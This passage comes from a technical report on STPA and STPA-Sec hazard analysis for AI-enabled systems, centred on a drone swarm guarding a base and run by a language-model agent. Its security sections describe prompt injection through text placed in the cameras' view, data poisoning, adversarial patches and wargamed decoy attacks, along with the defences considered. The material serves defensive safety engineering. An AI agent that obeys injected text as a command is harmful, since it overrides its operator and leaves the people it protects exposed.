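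Drawing this loop for the swarm shows that developers who rely on reports from the field will hear mostly about false alerts. A false alert annoys an operator, who can report it, but a missed intruder goes unreported unless somebody later finds the cut fence. The developers will therefore be tempted to raise the threshold, which makes the model miss more intruders. The base could correct this by staging intrusions and counting how many the swarm detects, but a diagram of the swarm in flight would not show the need for these tests.

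In the Aerospace Corporation's other case, two language models search managers' weekly reports for problems that might affect several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at launch bases. One model picks out negative paragraphs. The other compares them across customers and flags those that are at least 65% similar for human review. Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures for this system. In one, a model developer sets tuning criteria, receives training results, and compares the achieved rate of false positives with the required rate. In another, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report bad news and checks how many negative items come in, because the models can only find problems that appear in the reports.

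The analysis produced more than 100 mitigations, many of them about staffing, peer review, tuning requirements and the choice of training data. The numbers should be treated with some caution, since the analysts postulated some of the loss scenarios by formula, three for each control structure. The contrast with the infrared system cannot be attributed to the models' positions alone, because the team chose to look less at development in that case. That choice has a drawback, as a team will rarely find faults in a process it has not included in its control structure.

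In an example Rismani and colleagues give for the sepsis model, the team that prepares the data could include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then score well in testing by detecting that suspicion, but be useless as an early warning. Analysts in the hospital would see only that the alarms come too late, not that the cause was the data team's choice of variables long before. The researchers also found missing feedback between the people who make datasets and the people who train models on them, who often work in different groups and at different times.

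Analysts have usually left development out of the control structure. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies and found only two that modelled development as well as operation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also covers only the operating phase, and lists systems that modify their own training among the cases it has not fully addressed. In such systems the slower development loop runs during operation, with the model as one of its controllers, so leaving it out would matter much more.

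The development loop is weaker for learned components than for ordinary software because, as Rismani and colleagues point out, developers do not control what the model learns and sometimes do not understand it. Senczyszyn and colleagues, for instance, responded to their drone's failures by adding training stages with progressively stronger wind and penalising flight too close to obstacles. These changes are commands to the training process, and developers have to measure their effect on the pilot. Their paper gives no results for the retrained drone, so it is unknown whether the changes worked.

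### How far to open the box

In all these diagrams, the learned component can be drawn as a single closed box, showing only its inputs and outputs. Analysts for a flight test of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed US Air Force jet, treated its learned pilot this way. With a closed box, the analysis needs no access to a supplier's model, and much of it still applies if the supplier replaces that model. Analysts can also list the information the controller would need and check whether its inputs could provide it.

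Learned components cause difficulty in the fourth step, where analysts ask whether a bad command came from a wrong process model or a wrong decision rule. For a conventional brake controller, an engineer can look up the variable that records a skid. For a learned pilot, Senczyszyn and colleagues could link failures to conditions such as wind, but they accept that causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited. Such a link is enough to set a wind limit, but developers can't use it to determine whether retraining has removed the weakness or only moved it to untested conditions.

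Qi and colleagues want analysts to model the inside of the learned component, which none of the studies in their survey did. DeepSTPA, their extension of STPA, continues the control structure diagram down to the individual layers of a neural network. This is probably too much detail for most teams, because a layer's output is a large array of numbers and nobody can say when it is unsafe.

Schulker's question-answering system suggests a better place to stop subdividing a learned component. Separating retrieval from the language model gives the analysts something to check, because a person can read the retrieved records and judge whether they are relevant. The swarm's agent has similar points that can be checked. The team can log how the agent interpreted the operator's intent, the mission plan it produced, and each call it made to the tool server, and draw these as separate parts of the diagram.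 They can leave the language model that connects these parts as a black box.

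## Finding unsafe control actions and turning them into constraints on the controller

Once the diagram shows who commands what, analysts ask when each command would lead to a hazard. Sending a drone to investigate a noise in the bushes is usually sensible, but it is dangerous if no other drone is watching that drone's stretch of fence. Leveson and Thomas therefore define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context, so most of the work in this third step is finding the contexts in which each command is unsafe.

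At this stage, analysts list unsafe control actions without asking why a controller would give such a command or whether a safeguard would catch it. They list a missing alert even if guards might spot the intruder anyway, because in the worst case the guards would not. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applied the method to the most advanced AI models, also left causes and mitigations for later. It found several unsafe control actions for each command.

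### Four ways a command can be unsafe

For every command, analysts check four possibilities:

1. Not giving the command leads to a hazard.
2. Giving it leads to a hazard.
3. Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order leads to a hazard.
4. Stopping it too soon or holding it too long leads to a hazard.

The last possibility applies only to commands that continue over time. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an aircraft's automatic brakes. If the computer brakes by holding a continuous command, it can end the command too soon. If it sends separate "start" and "stop" messages, the same mistake is a "stop" message that comes too early, so analysts find the problem either way.

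The second possibility includes giving the right type of command with the wrong amount or direction. For example, the brakes may come on at landing but too weakly to stop the aircraft, or harder on one side so that it swerves. Analysts therefore have to examine every value a command contains, such as the location in a swarm alert.

### The parts of an entry

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action with five parts: the source (the controller that gives the command), the type, the command, the context, and a link to one or more hazards. In the swarm team's UCA-05, "Drone does not issue alert when unidentified individual is present", the source is the drone, the type is "not provided", the command is "issue alert", and the context is the presence of an unidentified individual. The entry has no link to a hazard, but it clearly belongs to H-4, the failure to detect hostile activity.

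The entry would be more useful if it named the agent as the source, because the diagram by Walsh and colleagues has no controller called "drone" and the operator's alerts come from the agent. An analyst who later investigates a missing alert needs to know which controller should have sent it.

The context also needs revising, because "unidentified" describes what somebody knows about a person, and Leveson and Thomas want the context to state the actual conditions. A controller's false belief is a possible cause of the unsafe command, so it belongs in the fourth step. If an intruder wears a stolen uniform and the system identifies him as friendly, he is no longer "unidentified", and the entry, read literally, does not cover him. A more precise version is "Agent does not issue an alert when an unauthorised person is at the perimeter [H-4]".

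Beginners also tend to put the outcome where the context should be, as in "Agent does not issue an alert, resulting in a break-in". An analyst can't turn that into a constraint because it doesn't specify when the agent should issue an alert.

Linking each unsafe control action to a hazard also helps check the list of losses from the first step. For example, "Agent sends a drone to hover over houses outside the fence" may not lead to any of the swarm's eight hazards, because the team left the neighbours' privacy off its list of losses. The team should reconsider that omission before deleting the entry.

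### Two commands from the swarm

The table applies the four types to two of the agent's commands, "issue alert" and "leave route to investigate". Walsh and colleagues' drones automatically leave their routes to investigate ambiguous signatures, and an attacker can exploit this behaviour with decoys. Entry A-1 is the tightened version of the team's UCA-05, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Type | Issue alert | Leave route to investigate |
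|---|---|---|
| Not given | A-1: Agent does not issue an alert when an unauthorised person is at the perimeter [H-4] | R-1: Agent does not send a drone to investigate when an unexplained signal could be an intruder and no camera covers the place [H-4] |
| Given | A-2: Agent issues an alert when no unauthorised person is at the perimeter [H-3] | R-2: Agent sends a drone off its route when no other drone covers its stretch [H-4] |
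| Given | A-3: Agent issues an alert when the link to the operator is unsecured [H-5] | R-3: Agent sends a drone off its route when its battery is too low for the detour and the flight home [H-7, H-8] |
| Given, with a wrong value | A-4: Agent issues an alert with the wrong location when an unauthorised person is at the perimeter [H-3, H-4] | R-4: Agent sends a drone to the wrong place when an unexplained signal could be an intruder [H-4] |
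| Wrong time | A-5: Agent issues an alert too late after an unauthorised person reaches the perimeter [H-4] | R-5: Agent sends a drone after the source of the signal has moved on [H-4] |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because an alert is a single message | R-6: Agent keeps a drone off its route too long when no other drone covers its stretch [H-4] |

The "leave route" control action is dangerous in more varied ways than "issue alert", although people worried about the swarm's AI would probably look at the alerts first.

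### Enumerating the contexts

The contents of a table like this one depend on who does the analysis. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the third step as highly dependent on the analyst's expertise. John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, had tried to reduce that dependence some years earlier. In *Extending and automating a Systems-Theoretic hazard analysis for requirements generation and analysis*, he observed that people applied STPA ad hoc, without rigorous procedures, and he defined a mathematical structure for it.

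The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* represent an unsafe control action as a four-part tuple (source, type, command, context). The type is either "provided" or "not provided", and the analyst adds questions about timing afterwards. The context assigns a value to each relevant variable in the controller's process model. If the variables have *n*₁, *n*₂, ..., *n*ₖ possible values, there are *n*₁ × *n*₂ × ... × *n*ₖ contexts. Analysts judge each context twice, once for giving the command and once for withholding it.

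Teams can draw variables from the hazards. For "issue alert", H-3 and H-4 depend on who is at the perimeter (an authorised person, an unauthorised person or nobody), and H-5 depends on whether the link to the operator is secured. Most teams would also add the vision model's confidence that an intruder is present (high or low). That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts and 24 judgements.

| Who is there | Confidence | Link | Unsafe to issue an alert? | Unsafe to withhold it? |
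|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised person | High | Secured | No | Yes (H-4) |
| Unauthorised person | Low | Secured | No | Yes (H-4) |
| Unauthorised person | High | Unsecured | Yes (H-5) | Yes (H-4) |
| Unauthorised person | Low | Unsecured | Yes (H-5) | Yes (H-4) |
| Authorised person | High | Secured | Yes (H-3) | No |
| Authorised person | Low | Secured | Yes (H-3) | No |
| Authorised person | High | Unsecured | Yes (H-3, H-5) | No |
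| Authorised person | Low | Unsecured | Yes (H-3, H-5) | No |
| Nobody | High | Secured | Yes (H-3) | No |
| Nobody | Low | Secured | Yes (H-3) | No |
| Nobody | High | Unsecured | Yes (H-3, H-5) | No |
| Nobody | Low | Unsecured | Yes (H-3, H-5) | No |

The team can drop the confidence column here because it never changes an answer. The model's confidence doesn't affect whether an unreported intruder is dangerous or whether an alert is false. It does help explain why the agent might get things wrong, so the team returns to it in the fourth step. "Authorised person" and "nobody" also get the same answers, so merging them and dropping confidence reduces the 12 rows to 4.

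When an unauthorised person is present and the link is unsecured, both answers are "yes", so the agent creates a hazard whether or not it sends the alert. Software can find such conflicts by comparing the two columns. In Thomas's example of a train door controller, opening the doors of a moving train is hazardous, but so is keeping them shut when passengers must evacuate. His solution is to move the passengers to other cars, stop the train and then open the doors.

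Thomas also found conflicts for a nuclear plant's main steam isolation valve. The valve's table has 16 contexts, from four variables with two values each. In seven of them, something has ruptured and the backup cooling is inadequate. Leaving the valve open may then spread contamination, while closing it cuts off the only cooling that works. Thomas suggests that it may be best to keep the valve open until the operators find a solution, but that choice cannot be derived from a table. For the swarm, the designers could add a second secured channel, or let the agent send a code word that would mean nothing to an eavesdropper.

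### How the tables grow and how to prune them

Each new variable multiplies the number of rows. If the team adds visibility, battery level and cover from another drone to the 12 contexts, with two values each, it has 96 contexts and 192 judgements for one command. If it also asks whether the command could come too early or too late in each context, it has 384 judgements.

Thomas's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013) describes several ways to keep this manageable. The most useful is to choose broader variables. For the train's door controller, a single variable can record whether there is an emergency that requires evacuation, whether the cause is fire, smoke or toxic gas. Four broad variables with two values each give 16 contexts in which to check whether keeping the doors shut is unsafe. The chapter fits these into six rows by writing "doesn't matter" wherever a variable has no effect. Ten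 individual sensor readings with two values each would produce 1,024 rows, and Thomas considers it unreasonable to ask engineers to read a table that long.

Continuous quantities also need only a few values. A train's speed can be any number, but for the doors it matters only whether the train is moving. The values must still cover every possibility. "Open" and "closed" don't fully describe a door's position, because it can also be half open.

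For larger tables, analysts can write rules that software uses to fill in the rows. Three rules fill the 16 rows for leaving the steam valve open, and the chapter reports tables with hundreds of rows that needed only a few rules. The software can also flag rules that contradict each other and rows that no rule covers.

*A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) uses *t*-way combination, a technique from software testing. It selects a small set of rows in which every combination of values for any *t* variables appears at least once. Six rows are enough for ten two-valued variables when *t* = 2. This saves a lot of work but is risky in a hazard analysis. Any three of those variables have eight combinations of values, which cannot all appear in six rows, so the analysts may miss a danger that requires three particular conditions at once.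 Merging rows by marking a variable "doesn't matter" is safer, because the analysts have at least decided that the variable has no effect.

### Turning entries into constraints

A controller constraint states what a controller must do, or must not do, to avoid an unsafe control action. Analysts usually get it by inverting the entry, which takes little thought:

| Unsafe control action | Constraint after inversion |
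|---|---|
| A-1 | The agent must issue an alert when an unauthorised person is at the perimeter |
| A-2 | The agent must not issue an alert when no unauthorised person is at the perimeter |
| A-5 | The agent must not issue an alert too late after an unauthorised person reaches the perimeter |
| R-1 | The agent must send a drone to investigate when an unexplained signal could be an intruder and no camera covers the place |
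| R-2 | The agent must not send a drone off its route when no other drone covers its stretch |

The constraint from R-2 is nearly testable, but "covers" needs a definition. The one from A-5 cannot be tested until "too late" is replaced with a number. Leveson and Thomas write "within TBD seconds" in such cases, which at least makes the missing number obvious. Read strictly, R-1 would send the drones after every fox, because almost any rustle *could* be an intruder. The agent also cannot satisfy both R-1 and R-2 if a signal comes from a place no camera covers while every drone is the only one on its stretch.

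The constraint from A-1 has two possible meanings. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, point out that "not provided" can mean that the controller must send the command at every step while the context lasts, or that it must send it at least once before the context ends. If the agent runs ten steps a second and an intruder is in view for a minute, the first reading requires 600 alerts. The second requires only one, which could come in the last second, after the intruder has crossed the fence.

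A-1 also depends on whether somebody is authorised, which the agent cannot observe directly. It has detections from the vision model, each with a score, and perhaps a reading of the machine-readable tags that the defending team planned for friendly forces. No one can check from the agent's logs alone whether it obeyed a rule about who was really there.

To repair the constraint, the team needs a time limit and a condition that somebody can measure. The time limit comes from the mission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder takes 60 seconds from coming into view to getting over the fence and out of sight. The operator takes 20 seconds to read an alert and call the guards, who take 30 seconds to arrive. The swarm then has 10 seconds. The team can write one constraint for the whole path from camera to operator and another for the agent:

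- The swarm must deliver an alert, with the person's location, to the operator within 10 seconds of an unauthorised person coming into a camera's view.
- When the vision model reports a person with a score of at least 0.7 and no readable friendly tag, the agent must send the operator one alert, with the person's location, within 2 seconds.

An engineer can test the agent's constraint by playing recorded detections to the agent and timing its alerts. The limit of one alert prevents the flood of alerts, and the time limit prevents an alert that comes as the intruder disappears. But the agent can meet this constraint while somebody breaks in, if the vision model gives a crouching figure a score of only 0.4. The constraint on the whole swarm covers that case, and testers can check it by staging intrusions, because they know who is there. This constraint leaves the cameras and the vision model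 8 seconds to produce a usable detection. No vision model will manage that every time, so the owners must also set the share of staged intrusions that the swarm may miss.

More recent tools build this kind of repair into the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to help write the STPA. The tool's principles include measurable constraints, verification methods and assigned responsibility. When its developers applied the four types to the tool itself, they found hazards such as a report being emailed with unresolved validation errors.

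People still have to resolve conflicts. Petzold and von Hanxleden can automatically generate a model of a controller's behaviour from the unsafe control actions, but they assume that somebody has already removed any contradictions. For the swarm, someone has to decide what the agent should do about an intruder when the agent's only link is unsecured.

### What a complete table covers

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete", meaning that no other kind of unsafe command exists. This is believable because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can only have the wrong content, timing or duration. However, the list did not include "applied too long" until 2011, after Thomas's procedure had revealed unsafe actions that earlier analyses had missed.

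The claim covers only the types. A team can finish the table by checking every listed command against every type, but the table contains only the commands that somebody put in the diagram. If a technician can switch a camera off for maintenance and nobody drew that command, the finished table will have no empty cell to show that the command is missing.

A missing context is just as hard to notice. In the 12 rows for "issue alert", the link is either secured or unsecured, but it can also be down. Adding that value gives 18 contexts and 36 judgements, and raises the question of what a drone should do when it sees an intruder and can't tell anyone. Thomas's slides give every door controller variable an "unknown" value, which would also be useful for the swarm because the agent often won't know who is at the fence.

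*An STPA Primer* describes Thomas's procedure as complete for the conditions that the engineers consider, but incomplete if they leave out an important condition or misjudge a row. When his group applied the procedure to older tables that had relied on expert review, they always found missing entries. This is good evidence that expert review alone isn't enough, although it comes from the people who developed the procedure.

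The primer says misjudged rows are more likely than omitted conditions. That may be true for a train door, which has few relevant conditions and a long record of accidents to learn from. It is less convincing for a drone at a fence, where the conditions include weather, animals, crowds and anything an intruder might try. The drone team should probably spend less time rechecking its 24 answers and more time asking guards and pilots what other conditions might be present when the agent has to decide.

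Commands missing from the diagram are easier to look for, because the swarm's tool server lists the functions the agent can call and the team can compare that list with the diagram line by line. This does not work if the agent can write and run its own code, because the list is then no longer fixed.

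## From unsafe control actions to attack scenarios

An entry such as "Agent does not issue an alert when an unauthorised person is at the perimeter" describes a dangerous event but does not explain how it could happen. In the fourth step, analysts look for loss scenarios that would explain it and begin to consider attackers. They look for accidents and attacks together because a single constraint may prevent both.

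### Where a scenario can start

For years, analysts worked from a diagram of the control loop labelled with possible flaws. Outside input to the controller can be wrong or missing, its process model can be incomplete, and its decision rule can be flawed or out of date. Between the controller and the process, an actuator can respond late, or another controller can send a conflicting command. An unanticipated disturbance can affect the process, and feedback to the controller can be inaccurate, late or missing. Analysts took one unsafe control action and asked whether each flaw around the loop could explain it.

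This produces plenty of ideas but no clear point at which to stop. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) quotes a complaint that writing scenarios feels ad hoc compared with the strict form of the third step. He proposes a top-down form with four classes of scenario, one for each place in the loop where the problem can start. Analysts derive all four from the unsafe control action, almost by filling in blanks. The table shows the four scenarios for the missed alert. The operator takes the place of the controlled process because the operator receives the alert.

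| Where the trouble starts | General form for a missing command | The missed alert | An attack that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The input correctly shows the context, but the controller does not give the command | The detections show an intruder, but the agent sends no alert | False alarms fill the agent's memory until it discounts real detections |
| Feedback | The context is true, but the input does not adequately show it | An intruder is there, but the detections do not show one | The intruder wears a disguise |
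| Path to the process | The controller gives the command, but the process does not receive it | The agent sends an alert, but it does not reach the operator | Radio jamming |
| Controlled process | The process receives the command but does not respond | The operator receives the alert but does nothing | A flood of alerts from many drones |

The attacks come from the attacking team's list in the exercise by Walsh and colleagues, but their placement in the table is illustrative.

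Some commands are dangerous when the controller gives them, such as the Mars lander's command to shut down its engines in the air. For these, analysts reverse the last two forms, so that the controller does not give the command but the process receives it anyway, or behaves as if it had. A forged command can cause this, and Thomas includes spoofing and tampering among the causes. An analyst who studied only the controller would miss these scenarios, because the controller behaves correctly in them.

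The four scenarios are deliberately broad. Analysts look for solutions at this level, then refine the scenarios with more design detail and look for solutions again. To refine a scenario, they can ask people who know the system why the controller would act that way, which took less than 15 minutes on one real project. For more rigour, they go through the parts of a generic controller: its responsibilities, its decision rule, its process model and how it updates that model, its operating modes, and its other inputs. In either case, they have to consider causes that involve no failure as well as those that do.

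Thomas uses the Mars lander to show how to find the second sort of cause. If the touchdown sensor reports a landing while the spacecraft is still in the air, and the sensor is working as specified, it must have measured a vibration above its threshold. An analyst who knows nothing about landing legs can then ask what could shake the footpads in the air. A mechanical engineer can answer that the legs unfolding or the parachute opening could do so.

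Thomas lists 14 applications of the new form, in fields from nuclear power to online software, and reports that in every one, analysts found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. But a second look at a complex system is likely to find something new whatever method is used, and several of the applications came from his own university. He also acknowledges that the form takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to use.

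### A landing that nobody attacked

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas work through an example in which an autonomous aircraft, supervised by a remote operator, is about to land on an aircraft carrier. The unsafe control action is that the aircraft's controller orders a waveoff (an aborted landing) when too little fuel is left.

The controller's decision rule is to wave off immediately if the crosswind is too high for a landing, and its process model records the crosswind as too high. But the aircraft has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site. It infers one from its sideslip at altitude (how far it is moving sideways through the air), and the wind at the deck may be much weaker.

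The operator could still save the aircraft with a command that forces it to land, so the analysts examine the operator in the same way. The unsafe control action here is the operator's failure to force a landing when fuel is too low. The operator knows about the fuel and has a report that the crosswind at the surface is acceptable. The aircraft does not send the operator its own assessment of the crosswind. The operator therefore expects an ordinary landing and has no reason to step in. When the aircraft aborts without warning, the operator's natural reaction is to request another landing, which the aircraft will abort for the same reason.

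Every reading in this story can be accurate. The sideslip really is high, the crosswind at the surface really is acceptable, and the fuel really is low. The flaws are in the design:

- The designers left out a crosswind measurement because they considered it redundant.
- The software treats sideslip at altitude as if it were crosswind at the landing site, and aborts before the aircraft is low enough for a better measurement.
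- The software gives crosswind priority over low fuel.
- The aircraft confirms the landing to the operator without taking crosswind into account.

In Thomas's form, the waveoff starts in the controller if the controller has the correct fuel reading. "Correct input" in that class means only the input that shows the context of the unsafe control action. Analysts still have to look for another input that could override it, in this case the sideslip.

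### What an attacker would need to falsify

An attacker could cause the same loss by falsifying only the sideslip reading. On a calm day, the report that reaches the operator is already true, and it helps the attacker by giving the operator no reason to intervene. The attacker does not need to tamper with the fuel gauge either, because an aircraft that starts with enough fuel for three approaches will use it up if the false reading persists.

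The attack is this easy in theory because the controller has nothing to compare the sideslip with. If the ship measured the crosswind and sent it to both the aircraft and the operator, an attacker would have to falsify two independent readings. The measurement would also help prevent the accident.

Another remedy is to let low fuel override crosswind, but an attacker could then falsify the fuel reading to make the aircraft land in a gale. Analysts therefore have to go through the four classes again after each design change. The analysis does not establish how hard it would be to falsify a sideslip reading on a particular aircraft, so someone who knows the sensor has to judge that.

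### Three attacks on learned components

Learned components can be used to mislead a controller in ways that conventional software cannot. Walsh and colleagues single out adversarial patches, poisoned training data and injected prompts. Any of them could stop the swarm from reporting an intruder, but each defeats a different constraint.

An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to make a vision model misclassify objects. The camera still produces an accurate image, but the model's detections are wrong. If the patch keeps an intruder's score below the 0.7 alert threshold, the agent still satisfies its own constraint, but the system violates the 10-second limit on the whole path from camera to operator.

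An attacker can poison training data by adding misleading examples so that the model learns the wrong classification. In flight, the effect looks the same as that of a patch, but the broken constraint applies to the developers, who should train only on data from sources they can trust and release only versions they have tested. If the control structure leaves out development, analysts have no arrow to link this attack to. Tests may also miss the attack, since a model can learn something false about a kind of scene that is absent from the test images.

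An injected prompt is text from an attacker that a language model treats as an instruction. The swarm's agent should take instructions only from the operator and treat everything else it receives as information. An injected prompt breaks that constraint by making feedback work as a command. The attacking team's list includes prompt injection "in physical environment", which presumably means placing text in view of the drones' cameras. The agent may then make a correct detection but withhold the alert because the injected text overrides the detection, as the sideslip overrode the fuel reading in the carrier landing.

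These differences affect which defences can work. A more robust vision model may resist adversarial patches but will not stop the agent from following somebody else's instructions. A tool server that blocks any call to send drones outside the base will do so whatever text prompted the call, but it can't supply an alert that the agent never sent.

### Three ways past the swarm

Because the attackers in the exercise did not know the whole design, they prioritised attacks that should work on any swarm of this kind and identified the reconnaissance they would need for the rest. The defenders prioritised mitigations that would cover several scenarios. Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attackers' 21 ideas in more detail, all aimed at the missed alert, UCA-05. The outcomes are judgements made in a wargame rather than measurements.

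In the simplest attack, intruders dress as the base's own troops, because the swarm guarding the base must not raise an alert for those troops. The defenders' mitigation was to identify friendly forces with AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read. The attack was then judged in the exercise to fail, since an intruder in the right uniform but without a tag would still set off an alert. However, an attacker would now need a tag, and a printed marker contains no secret. The defenders should therefore also consider stolen and copied tags, and how the swarm treats a soldier whose tag is covered in mud.

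In another attack, the intruders wear adversarial patches. The defenders considered adversarial training, which means training the model on such attacks so that it learns to resist them, and processing the images to make patches less effective. The judged outcome was that this needs to be tested. Analysts can use STPA-Sec to locate where a patch acts in the control loop and identify the constraint it defeats, but they cannot establish through discussion how often a given patch fools a given model.

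In the decoy attack, the attackers create ambiguous signatures in one place to draw the drones off their routes, and enter at another. In the exercise, the defenders had no mitigation and the attack was judged to succeed. The attack does not require any learned component to make a mistake, because the signatures really are ambiguous and the drones are designed to investigate them.

The decoy attack is much easier to find from R-2 in the earlier table, "Agent sends a drone off its route when no other drone covers its stretch", than from the missed alert. An analyst who starts from the missed alert finds that no camera was watching, and then has to ask why. The constraint from R-2 blocks the attack however convincing the decoy is. It also means that some signals will go uninvestigated when no drone can be spared, and the attackers had also thought of triggering investigations by two drones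 at once. The base would need something else to send, such as a foot patrol.

### Leaks that change no command

Suppose somebody eavesdrops on the radio link and records the patrol routes. The agent still gives the right commands at the right time, and the drones carry them out. Thomas's four classes all explain a command that is wrong, missing or ineffective, so none of them leads an analyst to the eavesdropper.

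Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, argue that STPA-Sec pays too little attention to security problems that do not affect safety, above all confidentiality. In a cooling system, for example, analysts examine when the command "increase the water flow" is dangerous, but not whether the channel that carries it is secure. The control structure diagram also omits anything outside the control loop. They add that the guide words come from safety work and give little help with information security. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) and Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) had reported similar gaps.

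Yu et al.'s own comparison suggests that the criticism goes a little too far. They applied both STPA-Sec and their adaptation of it to a system that unlocks a car from a smartphone over Bluetooth. STPA-Sec also found a leak, in which the phone registers successfully with the server but somebody obtains the account name and password. One scenario behind it was an eavesdropper on the path. However, the analysts had listed "sensitive information is leaked" as a vulnerability in the first step, and were looking for leaks when they filled in the table. A team less interested in confidentiality might well not have written that entry.

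### Following the data

The adaptation replaces the control structure with a diagram of data flows. Each box is a function, such as "check data" or "encrypt data", that takes inputs, applies an algorithm and produces outputs. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) used an earlier version in *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* to study how cars receive diagnostic requests and software updates. Data enters through a vehicle interface, crosses the car's internal network, and reaches an end device such as a control unit.

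For each function, they considered whether it could cause a hazard by not running properly, by running, or by taking too long. If somebody bypasses a check and it then reports "OK", that counts as not running properly. They identified 17 insecure function behaviours. To explain these, they considered each function's algorithm, its inputs, how other functions call it, the available computing power and the network links, and arrived at 23 loss scenarios. Three of the scenarios involve leaks, including an unprotected link that an adversary can read. Most of the others involve tampering, blocking or delay.

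They also worked through a more detailed case, in which a control unit receives new software on the manufacturer's premises, so the attacker may be an insider with time and some knowledge of the system. In one scenario, a fake vehicle interface without a working integrity check replaces the real one. The constraints are to protect the interface from replacement and, if that fails, to detect the fake and refuse to provide services with it.

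Yu and colleagues compared their scenarios with a threat-first analysis from EVITA, a project on vehicle security. All ten of EVITA's attack methods matched at least one scenario, and some scenarios, including the bypassed check, had no counterpart in EVITA. The result is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding, because a scenario as broad as "Data is modified when transmitting on links" will match many attacks.

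In the data-flow version, Yu et al. exclude development errors and random hardware failures, so their analysis no longer covers accidents and attacks together. A data-flow diagram also doesn't show who has authority over whom. In the later paper, Yu et al. recommend the data-flow version to designers of a system's technical structure and STPA-Sec to people who decide what the system should do, which seems the right division.

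### Giving security equal weight

STPA-SafeSec (Friedberg et al., 2017) combines STPA and STPA-Sec in one framework and keeps the control structure. According to Yu et al., it adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure to real components. Analysts can therefore record the radio firmware behind an arrow labelled "position report", which a plain control structure has no place for. Howard (2019), in *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, objects that some of STPA-SafeSec's security techniques need a finished design or even an existing system, which delays the search for security flaws.

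Howard's broader complaint is that security remains "second-class" to safety throughout the STPA family. His first remedy stayed close to STPA-Sec, and security problems that did not affect safety were hard to find with it. In his next version, analysts looked for attackers and causes in the same step, which became too complicated because they had to handle the remaining accidents and most of the security issues at once.

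Howard's final version, SE-STPA (Security-Enhanced STPA), has a separate step for analysing attackers, after the unsafe control actions are identified and before the search for their causes. Analysts describe each adversary's resources and intent, mark the controllers and links where somebody could manipulate the system, and decide how many of these points each adversary can use, given its capabilities. They then write corresponding constraints, which Howard also checks in Event-B, a formal modelling language. In his study of a multi-drone system, the adversaries ranged from nation states to curious individuals and people who cause harm unintentionally.

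This introduces threats earlier in the analysis, though still after losses and commands. It probably makes leaks harder to overlook, because the analysis lists each adversary and its goal, including any adversary who only wants to read the data. But the results then depend partly on guesses about what each adversary can do, which STPA-Sec postpones. Howard leaves a direct comparison with other combined methods to future work, so it is unclear how much more SE-STPA finds.

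### The swarm's sensitive information

The swarm is a fair test of the criticism because both teams listed "loss of sensitive information" and hazards that lead to it. One of these hazards, transmission on an unsecured channel, led directly to A-3 in the third step, "Agent issues an alert when the link to the operator is unsecured". STPA-Sec can therefore identify a confidentiality problem by analysing a command, if the analysts have listed the hazard and treat the state of the link as part of the context.

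The attackers' results support the critics, however. The attackers ranked the loss of sensitive information as the one they most wanted to cause, but none of the 20 attacks that Walsh and colleagues list by name is plainly an attempt to read or copy information. The list includes collisions, jamming, drained batteries and false alerts. A few of the attacks could end in a leak, for instance if a drone without GPS strays over the fence and somebody picks it up. The attackers worked from unsafe control actions, and eavesdropping doesn't require one. But this is one exercise, and the team may have had other reasons for its choices.

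Tracing data through the swarm shows several places where it could leak. The agent sends patrol routes to the drones, the cameras send images to the vision model, and a drone may store some of those images. Analysts can easily miss the theft of feedback, because they look for feedback that is wrong, late or absent, and a stolen copy of a correct video is none of these. If the language model runs on a supplier's servers, every prompt sends mission information off the base. If the developers collect images to retrain the vision model, those images leave the base too. The swarm's diagram shows neither of these last two flows, because neither is a command or feedback during a flight.

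For a system like the swarm, a team can keep the control structure and go over it once more, asking at each arrow, data store and outside service who else could read the data there and which of the listed losses would follow. A system that mainly handles information, such as Schulker's tool for answering questions about military orders, probably also needs a full data-flow diagram.

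## Writing the results as requirements and formal constraints

After the fourth step, the swarm team has tables of unsafe control actions and a list of loss scenarios. A supplier can't build from these or show that it has finished, so the team rewrites each constraint as a requirement, which is a numbered, checkable statement about one component. The team can also write the most important constraints in mathematical notation, so that a computer can check whether the design ever violates them.

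### One constraint from the swarm

The constraint from R-2, which would block the decoy attack, is "The agent must not send a drone off its route when no other drone covers its stretch." To make it testable, the team has to define "covers". Based on the refined version of H-4, they could define it to mean that drones observe the stretch at least once every *T* seconds.

The choice of *T* affects how quickly the guards must arrive. The invented timings for the alert used all of the 60 seconds that an intruder needs, and they assumed that a camera was already watching. If drones pass only every *T* seconds, an intruder may have a head start of *T* seconds. If the base moves a guard post so that the guards arrive in 10 seconds instead of 30, *T* can be 20.

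| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | REQ-017 |
| Text | The agent shall not order a drone off its route unless other drones will observe its stretch at least once every 20 seconds until it returns |
| Source | Unsafe control action R-2; hazard H-4; losses L-1 to L-4 |
| Responsible component | The agent |
| Information needed | Which stretches each camera has observed, with times |
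| Assumption | Guards arrive within 10 seconds of a call |
| Verification | Testers set off decoys in simulation and at the fence, then compare the camera logs with the 20-second limit |

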